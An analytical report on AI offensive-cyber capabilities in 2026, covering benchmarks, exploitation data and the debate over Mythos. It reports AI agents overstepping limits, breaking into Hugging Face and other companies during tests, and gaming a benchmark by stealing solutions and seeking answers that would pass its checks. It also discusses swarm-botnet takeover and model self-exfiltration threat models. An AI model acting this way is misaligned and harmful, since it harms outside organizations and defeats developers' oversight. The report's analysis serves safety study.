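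Researchers had asked for more realistic tests well before the argument over Mythos. In March 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, called existing evaluations "ad-hoc" and argued that testers should examine the whole chain of an attack. That October, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reported that models did well on knowledge questions and basic challenges but struggled in realistic contests where they had to attack and defend at once. A year later that description was out of date, but CAIBench's recommendation to check whether benchmark scores predict success in professional security work still stands.

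Tests that follow an attack over many steps have improved since then. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that a model may write good code and analyze a network well, yet fail to put those tasks in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular said that single-task tests therefore underestimate the risk, but its example suggests they overestimate it, since a model that passes each part and fails the whole is less dangerous than its scores imply. On Irregular's multi-step scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%, so this weakness is shrinking quickly.

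Few tests yet include defenders who react to an attack. *CyberPersistBench* (September 2026) tests whether a model can install malware and keep it running on a machine with security controls, which the institute's ranges don't measure. But those controls are set in advance, and the paper acknowledges that nobody adapts them to what the attacker does. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* called for tests with active defenders.

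*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes one test that the AI Security Institute ran on a system it really uses. Models looked for security mistakes in the institute's own cloud environment, but they had its permission and didn't have to hide from anyone.

Adding defenders would make the ranges more realistic but the scores harder to compare. If a model succeeds against one security team and fails against another, the difference may come from the teams. Human defenders also learn from each attack, so the tenth run wouldn't be the same test as the first. AI defenders would be easier to reset, but a win over them would depend as much on the defending model as on the attacker. The institute would probably have to publish results against several kinds of defender, just as McFadyen and colleagues want results at several budgets.

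## The expected wave of attacks after Mythos

Tests on simulated networks can show whether a model can carry out an attack, but not how many attackers will use the model. In spring 2026, some officials and commentators expected serious attacks to follow soon after Mythos Preview, but many practitioners did not. By December, there was enough data on real attacks to compare with both views.

### The alarm in spring 2026

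Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models, according to Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). A few days after the launch, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, posted a video calling Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

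In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, the video's presenter, later regretted saying that. He had reasoned that Mythos could find major zero-days in every important browser and operating system, that the best state hackers have similar skills, and that those hackers can break into any ordinary computer if they try. But a serious flaw in each system may not be enough to gain full access, and only the very best hackers can break into an iPhone remotely. He also conceded that releasing Mythos widely with strict safeguards would probably have been fine. He still thought AI required a major response, whether or not Mythos was much better than its rivals.

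On June 22, the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said that frontier models would transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took this to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no classified evidence.

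The agencies did not predict how many attacks would follow or how bad they would be, so it is hard to say whether they were right. They advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported software and practice responding to incidents, and acknowledged that none of these measures was new. Practitioners who thought the alarm was overblown gave much the same advice.

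### Why practitioners doubted that attacks would follow

Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, told Reuters there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how Mythos would perform in the field.

Evans doubted how quickly the model's ability would turn into attacks, not the ability itself. A month earlier, in Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), he had called the model a significant advance in a trend that favors attackers and said he was glad that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access. He also rebutted several dismissive arguments, including that humans could have found the same flaws ("But humans didn't"). He had a stake in the alarm, since Semgrep sells code security and he advised companies to spend more on it.

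David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought finding flaws had never been the hard part. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he told Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*). He added that Mythos did little to address social engineering, in which attackers trick an employee into letting them in. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Reuters that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour and that most threats didn't rely on AI.

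Jeremiah Grossman, chief executive of the security startup Root Evidence, made the most developed version of the argument on the day Mythos launched. In *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing*, Grossman (2026) wrote that attackers had only ever exploited 1 to 2% of known CVEs. He argued that criminals run a business and keep using the few flaws that are profitable, so AI would mostly add to the vulnerabilities they already ignore.

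Grossman suggested two reasons why attackers ignore so many flaws. They may be satisfied with their existing methods, in which case more flaws would change little. Or there may be too few attackers to use everything that is exposed, a shortage that software able to do an attacker's work could fill. The 1 to 2% figure is consistent with both explanations. Zach Lewis, who runs security at a health sciences university in St. Louis, was worried about the second, and told Fortune that people with no background in coding could deploy an agent to attack for them.

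### The steps between a flaw and a loss

basicsarehard, in *Mythos Zero Days Aren't the Real Problem*, gives a typical example. An attacker exploits a flaw in a firewall that faces the internet. The firewall runs a service with high privileges, which has a direct path to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts across the company's Windows network. The author blames the network's design more than the flaw, because a better design would have contained the break-in.

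| Step | What usually limits attackers | What AI had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown flaw | Expert time | Much cheaper; Evans cites two researchers who found over 100 kernel bugs for about $4 each |
| Write an exploit | Expert time | Much faster, even for browsers |
| Exploit a flaw that already has a patch | Getting there before defenders install it | Probably faster, and at least one group had automated it |
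| Trick an employee | Research and persuasion | Easier to personalize, but already effective without AI |
| Move through the network | Skill and stealth | Faster, but often noisy |
| Get paid | Whether the victim gives in | No clear change |

Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each attack, with 20 on the exploit, 50 inside the network and 30 on everything else. If AI eliminates the work on the exploit, the attack takes 80 hours and the gang can carry out 25% more attacks. If AI also halves the time inside the network, the attack takes 55 hours and the gang can carry out about 80% more. Grossman's argument therefore applies more strongly to a model that only finds flaws than to agents that also handle the later steps.

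Elze took a similar position in *Mythos memory loss and the part InfoSec keeps missing*. He wrote that anyone who denied Mythos was impressive was "coping", but that people were fixating on the most dramatic part of the story and forgetting how attackers usually get in.

### What the exploitation data showed

Anthropic's partners were the only ones with this kind of ability only briefly. GPT-5.5 went on sale within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September with restrictions. In October, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that XBOW had used a public model to build a Chrome exploit in six days. The exploit combined three bugs and could run code on the victim's Windows computer. Google has fixed all three bugs.

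Three organizations published counts of the flaws that attackers had used. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives Google's figures. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analyzed a larger list that the security company VulnCheck maintains. Grossman's company, Root Evidence (2026), combined VulnCheck's list with CISA's, so its results are not independent of Garrity's.

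| Measure | Before | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 in 2025 | 17.6, January to August | Google |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 in 2025 | 11, January to August | Google |
| Flaws added to the exploited list | About 450, July to December 2025 | 495, January to June | VulnCheck |
| Median time from CVE to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days, January to June | VulnCheck |
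| Median time from patch to known exploitation | Not given | 116 days, to mid-July | Root Evidence |

Google counted a two-thirds rise in exploitation, while VulnCheck's list grew only 10% faster than in the previous six months. The two counts cover different periods and different software. A third of VulnCheck's new entries were in content management systems, many of them WordPress plugins. Neither comparison isolates the effect of Mythos, because both include the months before April.

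Google's researchers thought most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. The averages support this, since exploited zero-days rose by about three a month and other exploited flaws by about four. The researchers raised the possibility that attackers were using AI to study patches and write exploits for the flaws those patches fix.

VulnCheck's median fell by a third, but the number of flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, as in the two previous years. The median can fall even without faster attacks if fewer very old flaws are added to the list. Root Evidence found no broad acceleration. Its median was longer partly because it measured from the release of the patch and left out zero-days.

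The 116-day median can still be falsely reassuring, because Root Evidence also found that attackers exploited 33.5% of the patched flaws in its 2026 data within 30 days of the patch. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) puts the standard corporate patch cycle at 30 to 90 days, so a company on that cycle would patch about a third of these flaws too late.

Grossman's preferred statistic, the share of flaws that attackers exploit, is also less reassuring than it looks. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4% because the number of exploited flaws grew by 10% while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026) attributes part of the growth in CVEs to VulnCheck itself, which was assigning CVE numbers to a backlog of older flaws.

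#### Flaws that AI had found

Garrity checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI against VulnCheck's list, and 14 (1.3%) were on it, about the same share as for all flaws. Attackers had exploited one of the 126 published CVEs that he traced to Anthropic's findings. He concluded that the danger of AI-found flaws had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but that the risk wasn't imaginary.

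His data mostly covers flaws that defenders found and reported. It can show whether attackers are interested in those flaws, but not how many flaws attackers themselves find with AI, since attackers have no reason to credit the model. Attackers can move quickly when a flaw is useful to them. In February, before Mythos, one group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron had found the flaw.

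### Ransomware and other incidents

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) reported 1,073 victims in August, according to the security company NCC. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter, the most in any quarter so far, according to the research site Comparitech. Another count for the same quarter was almost 3,000. Many such counts rely on the gangs' own claims, and gangs sometimes exaggerate.

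The usual explanations for the record did not involve AI. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) pointed to competition between two gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) emphasized a finding by the security company Check Point that the ten largest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity. But if AI made it easier to start a gang, one would expect more small gangs. The counts don't show which tools the gangs used, so they are weak evidence for or against AI's involvement.

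Lindner's point about social engineering held up well. In October the incident-response company Coveware published an open letter to senior partners at law firms in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Coveware warned that several gangs were tricking partners by phone and email, without exploiting any software flaw, and predicted that most of the 100 largest US firms would be affected. These attacks don't require Mythos, although a language model could help with the research and the script.

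### Attacks that used AI

On May 11, Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). According to Reuters, the group planned to use it on a mass scale. This was close to what people had feared in April, but the group probably wasn't using Mythos, because few people outside Anthropic and its partners had it only five weeks after the launch.

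By the fall, attackers were using AI for much more than finding flaws. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on October 30, describes intrusions "at machine speed" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which let AI agents do the work of a penetration tester. Two weeks later, Google announced an attack that Otto (2026) called a first in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The hackers' system, exploit_agent, wrote and launched exploits with no person involved. In Anthropic's GTG-1002 case a year earlier, people had still approved the important steps.

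*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the flaws exploit_agent used already had patches. Both sides of the spring argument could cite this case, because the attackers didn't need new flaws, as Grossman had said, but AI ran the attacks without people, as the alarmed side had expected. Google also had a commercial interest in the findings, which *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026) presented together with the company's own AI defense product.

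### The argument from the absence of disaster

By May, some critics were citing the lack of any visible disaster as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. How much this proves depends on how likely a disaster would have been if Anthropic was right. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the threat was overstated. They think a quiet first month was 95% likely if it was overstated and 90% likely if it was real, because only vetted organizations had Mythos. The quiet month should then raise their confidence to only about 51%. If the whole period to December had been quiet, and they thought that was 95% likely if the threat was overstated but only 60% likely if it was real, their confidence should rise to about 61%.

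Whether 2026 was quiet is also debatable. *BlackFog Q3 2026 Ransomware Report* (Robb, 2026) reports that the security company recorded more publicly disclosed ransomware attacks than in any previous third quarter. BlackFog also reported an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that affected $6.3 billion in assets, potentially the largest crypto hack in history. The size of the loss doesn't show whether the attackers used AI. Still, nothing on record by December resembled the widespread collapse that the most alarming interpretations of Mythos implied.

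Wiblin listed several other reasons why a real threat might not have produced a visible disaster. Each of them, like Grossman's argument, has consequences that investigators could look for.

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Attackers succeed much more often once they have unrestricted models | Mixed |
| Defenders patched first | Attackers' new flaws are often ones defenders had already fixed | Weak, except for some well-funded projects |
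| Attacks went unseen | Investigators later trace break-ins back to spring 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Attackers adapt slowly | Use of AI grows as ready-made tools spread | Fits the cases from the fall |
| Finding flaws was never the constraint | Exploitation stays flat even after unrestricted models spread | Fits VulnCheck's data better than Google's |

Safeguards stopped some requests, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced cyber work in OpenAI's tests. But they didn't stop everyone, as Anthropic's own misuse reports show. Developers could help by publishing how many serious attempts they block and how often the same people later succeed with another model.

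The idea that defenders patched first has the least support. Garrity (2026) found that by July 21 only 27 patches had come out for the 1,611 findings on Anthropic's public list. That is probably an undercount, because Anthropic had stopped updating the list and he had separately found 126 published CVEs, but even 126 would be less than a tenth of the total. Firefox and curl fixed their flaws quickly, but most software doesn't have Mozilla's staff or a maintainer as persistent as curl's Daniel Stenberg. Evans asked how often different models find the same flaws, which nobody has answered. If they usually do, each patch also takes a flaw away from attackers, but otherwise an attacker can keep finding flaws that defenders missed.

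Hidden attacks are harder to rule out. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reported a 77% rise in previously undisclosed ransomware claims, but victims who keep quiet about an attack have usually noticed it. Google found that the new AI tools leave noisy traces, which makes it less likely that a large wave went unseen. But investigators are more likely to catch noisy attackers, so Google's finding is weak evidence about spies who take more care.

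Slow adaptation fits the timing best. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, told Reuters in May that getting the most out of Mythos took a lot of computing power and rigorous scaffolding. Criminals would have needed months to build that scaffolding or wait for someone else to build it, and by October several groups were using ready-made frameworks. If this is the main explanation, the expected wave was only delayed.

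The clearest test will come when attackers can run a comparable model on their own computers, where no developer can refuse a request or ban an account. Lindner predicted in April that China would have its own version of Mythos within five or six months, and that an open-source version would follow within a year or two. A jump in exploitation soon after such a release would probably mean that safeguards had been holding attackers back. If exploitation stays flat for a year or more, and criminals are still phoning law partners and breaking in through old firewalls, Grossman will have been right about what limits them.

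## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and the warning of an internet-wide botnet

In July 2026, developers began to disclose that AI agents had broken into real companies during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those companies. People had intended the other attacks of 2025 and 2026, even the most automated ones. The known harm from the test intrusions was small. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the worst of them when he warned that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Several well-known practitioners rejected the warning.

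In OpenAI's case, the agents used unknown software flaws to get out of a closed test environment, while in Anthropic's and Meta's cases someone had left internet access open by mistake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company didn't know whose system it was or which model powered it.

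Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with their usual cyber safeguards reduced. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 actions between early on July 9 and the afternoon of July 13, an average of 163 an hour. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message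 board they had improvised.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases, code repositories and messaging platform. They did little with this access. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym and a related test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and used accounts on four other online services.

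The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Most had already worked out the answer they needed by cheating. But some had read that the benchmark also checks whether the solver exploited the intended flaw, so they kept attacking to find a solution that would pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the earliest incidents happened in April and that the two affected organizations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

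| Model | Disclosed | What it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model | July 21 | Dozens of Hugging Face servers | Took credentials and a limited amount of private data |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | July 30 | One company's systems | Took credentials and reached several hundred database rows |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | July 30 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package | Stole a security company's credentials and used them |
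| An internal Anthropic model | July 30 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Broke in, then stopped |
| Meta's Muse Spark | August 5 | Another company's systems | Few details published |

Claude needed only basic techniques in these attacks, such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic saw a possible improvement in this, but acknowledged that three incidents were too few to be confident.

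Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed an incident involving one of its own models. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited one unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside testing company. Anthropic's three incidents had also involved Irregular's test environments, so the Meta and Anthropic cases are not fully independent, even though the developers are different.

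The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In one, an agent proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 hacked into a system during this test. But the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says they caused no known harm.

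### Whether the intrusions were a warning

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as people intend. Arun Sundararajan, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told ABC News that the incidents were a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". In his view, developers had told the models to hack things and hadn't built secure enough test environments.

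His description fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. Some of OpenAI's agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before it went ahead. Others refused to take part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This makes malice unlikely, but it won't reassure people in the AI-risk community, where many fear that a capable system will pursue a harmless goal by harmful means.

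Some practitioners were alarmed. Bruce Schneier, who had called the launch of Mythos a PR play, wrote that it "would be an international crisis" if a Chinese company's model had done this. He asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the law they had used against the creator of the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988. Hugging Face wrote that AI-driven attacks were "no longer theoretical" and that defenders needed AI to keep up.

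Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, agreed that the risk was real but argued that it was manageable. He told Johnson that companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for unusual behavior, with some loss of speed and capability. OpenAI's findings support him. The agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI tested them with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring after studying this attack.

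But having such controls doesn't guarantee a company will use them well. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its other systems this way, but not the tests that led to the attack. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, seven weeks before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face. Hartman's controls also wouldn't stop someone who runs an open model and wants it to attack.

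### What Amodei warned of

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the swarm of AI agents at Hugging Face had done little damage, but that a more capable one with a similar level of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that, 6 to 12 months later, agents like these might be able to seize "the entire internet" and hold it with a lasting botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls together. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

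Amodei's claim was more conditional than some reactions to it suggested. It rested on the assumption that developers would fail to fix the behavior OpenAI's agents had shown, and he did not predict that the takeover would happen. He was arguing for slower development so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.

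The conditions also make the warning hard to test. His 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, and if nothing happens by then, he could say that the capability existed but nobody released it, or that his warning had worked. He also didn't say what a takeover would involve. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, raised this point in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). She thought a takeover would be nearly impossible because the internet contains so many different networks and technologies, but said it was more useful to ask what "take over" meant in practice.

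The essay also makes the swarm sound more united than it was. Amodei borrowed METR's description of a "fanatically devoted collective", and the agents did divide the work and follow each other's instructions. But OpenAI also found agents that got in each other's way, argued over tactics and tried to stop the transfer of private data. A swarm like this could still do a lot of damage, though it might struggle to hold a worldwide network together for months.

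### Ciaran Martin's objections and the history of botnets

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's claim was "not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement. The essay doesn't explain any of this. Past botnets give some idea of how difficult each of these things would be to do.

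| Botnet | Approximate size | What stopped or contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | Several million Windows computers | A coalition blocked or registered the internet domains it would contact for orders |
| GameOver Zeus (2011) | 500,000 to 1 million computers | In 2014, police and security companies took control of the links between infected machines |
| Mirai (2016) | 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices at its peak | Its creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but others had already copied its code |
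| 911 S5 (2014) | 19 million internet addresses | In 2024, a US-led operation seized its servers and arrested its alleged administrator |

The FBI's director said that 911 S5 was probably the largest botnet ever. Its 19 million addresses were less than half a percent of the 4.3 billion possible under IPv4, the older and still widely used internet addressing system. Addresses are only a rough guide to the number of machines, but a botnet spanning "the entire internet" would be far larger than 911 S5.

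#### Spreading

The Morris worm of 1988 came closest to taking over the internet, infecting an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected. It worked on only two types of computer, which was enough at the time. Today an attacker would need flaws in many more kinds of system. AI could help most with this, since models can now find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software. No botnet so far has had a steady supply of new exploits for phones, servers and routers at once.

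Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. An attacker who did this might not need to break into each machine separately. In 2017, Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Hugging Face said that the agents had reached the systems that manage its source code, though it found no changes to the software it publishes. Madduluri's route could plausibly lead to an attack on the scale of NotPetya, but reaching Amodei's figure would take at least twenty such attacks.

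#### Persisting

Many botnets work only until someone cleans the infected machines or blocks their operators' commands. Restarting a device removed Mirai, although the device could quickly be reinfected if its owner didn't change the password. Conficker stayed on many computers for years after the coalition had made it nearly useless to its operators.

Agents could make both kinds of defense harder. In the Russian espionage case that Anthropic and Microsoft investigated, Anthropic said agents rebuilt the malware each time a security product detected it. Hugging Face said the system attacking it kept moving its control servers between public services. Hugging Face still removed the system within days, but the company had a security team and only one network to clean. Such a system would be much harder to remove from millions of home routers whose owners never update them.

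#### Escaping the police

A swarm with no operator might still be contained, even though there would be nobody to arrest. The coalition that contained Conficker didn't need to catch its creators first, because it only had to cut the infected machines off from their orders. Investigators also found a way to take control of GameOver Zeus, which had no central server to seize. A swarm that could redesign its communications during a takedown would be harder to stop, but it would still have to keep its models running somewhere.

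Martin was right that Amodei had asserted the most important part of his claim without explaining it. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, made much the same complaint to Sabin when he called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". But the danger could still be real even though Amodei didn't explain it. On the evidence so far, a botnet larger and harder to remove than any before it seems possible, but a takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 seems very unlikely.

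### Whether a model could escape onto other computers

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who resigned in September over safety, made a related claim on CBS News. According to Johnson, he said people could not "unplug" a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work on information security at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". He saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild.

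Some rough numbers show why he was so confident. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and running it requires all of them. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but one with a trillion weights at half a byte each would take up 500 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of 31 ordinary laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Sending one copy over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than two days. Splitting the model across many home computers would also make it extremely slow, because they would have to exchange data for every word it produced.

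Tait's argument is therefore strong against the idea that a frontier model could hide on ordinary people's computers. "Zero chance" goes too far, because data centers are also connected to the internet, and a model could in principle run in one that its developer doesn't control. The owners of those expensive machines would probably notice, though. Anthropic said that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its incidents, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes no attempt to do so.

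Coxon's argument doesn't cover agents whose model stays on its original computers. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the models ran on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands through a machine elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by ending the test runs and deactivating the internal model, which is close to the unplugging that Coxon thought impossible. But stopping agents this way requires knowing which model they run on, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its models until July 20, 11 days after the first action that Hugging Face recovered.

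Tait was talking about the most capable models, so his argument also leaves out smaller models with downloadable weights. Hugging Face ran one of these, GLM-5.2, on its own servers to analyze the attack, and a reader of its disclosure said that four small desktop AI machines could run it. Those machines have far less computing power than a supercomputer, but far more than a hacked camera. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed.

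A botnet doesn't need a model on every machine. Sabin reported that researchers at the company Calif used AI to build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. In an attack that combined the two approaches, a few agents would find the flaws and write the malware, and the infected devices would run only the malware.

#### What a swarm would cost

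Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, who had been the most alarmed practitioner after Anthropic's 2025 espionage report, was calmer about the botnet. He told Sabin that a swarm's need for models and computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." Ordinary botnets cost little to run once the devices are infected, he said, but a company that hosts a swarm's model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves.

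The need for computing power may be a fairly loose constraint. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AI Security Institute's hardest range cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running 1,000 agents nonstop for a month would cost about $8 million. Few criminals would spend that much on an experiment, but a government could, and thieves might use stolen accounts or hijacked servers. Lee's argument is stronger against a swarm that nobody sponsors, the kind Amodei was worried about, because it would have to find and keep its own source of computing power.

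### The case for taking the warning seriously

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, thought the intrusions deserved attention but told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He described the argument as saying that AI can hack everything, can therefore control everything, and will therefore kill everyone. Neither step follows, because OpenAI's agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and still lost that access within days, and controlling computers is very different from killing people.

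Amodei's botnet warning doesn't depend on the last step, however, and neither does the best argument for taking it seriously. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that none of their developers wanted to attack, and the damage was small largely because they were only after test answers. Agents whose goal required lasting access or widespread disruption could have done much more damage with the same credentials. The victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins by its models, and most companies have weaker security than Hugging Face. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked ABC News how a rural hospital would cope.

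The models have also improved since July. The internal model behind most of the attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Astra models have since beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest range, where Sol failed every time. This supports Amodei's assumption that capabilities would grow quickly, but the results from OpenAI's public safeguards count against his other assumption, that agents would go on misbehaving as badly as OpenAI's had.

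Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had a broader worry than hacking. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hubinger backed Coxon's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both were endorsing Coxon's resignation statement, so their comments don't support what Coxon said on television about unplugging models.

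Tait's hardware argument doesn't rebut Hubinger's claim, which was about future systems that might run on different machines or persuade people to keep them running. But the reported statement includes no reasoning for the 10%, and such personal estimates persuade many AI-risk researchers more than they persuade practitioners. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is more useful to an outsider, because Hubinger was in a position to know and had no obvious commercial reason to make it.

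Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation statement by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. Lichtenberg suggested that public anger over data centers had made the audience receptive, and noted that the attention was not evidence for the claim. The practitioners Johnson interviewed wanted more specific measures from the developers, including government oversight and truly independent review of how they contain their models. Amodei's offer to let evaluators work inside Anthropic would partly meet the demand for independent review.

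## How the security and AI-risk communities judge evidence

Practitioners and AI-risk researchers drew different lessons from the same intrusions in the summer of 2026. One possible reason is that the two communities have learned to judge evidence differently. Sociologists would call this a difference in epistemic culture, a term from the work of Karin Knorr Cetina. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology and argued that affinity, necessity and historical coincidence shape how each field comes to know what it knows.

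Her essay *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, for example, compares particle physicists with molecular biologists. In many sciences, a careful measurement counts as evidence, but the physicists she studied said that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". They had to combine their measurements with theory and simulations of the detector, and they spent more time on the detector than on the data. The molecular biologists relied more on trying variations and keeping whatever worked. The physicists took this approach because they could never see a particle directly and had to know every way their detector could produce misleading data, not because they were more rigorous.

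An exploit writer works more like the biologists, because they can change a failed exploit and run it again. Someone estimating the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet has nothing to run and must reason from indirect signs. This is only an analogy. Knorr Cetina watched scientists at work, but nobody seems to have watched security practitioners and AI-risk researchers judge the same claim. The existing studies look at one community at a time.

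### Studies of the AI safety field

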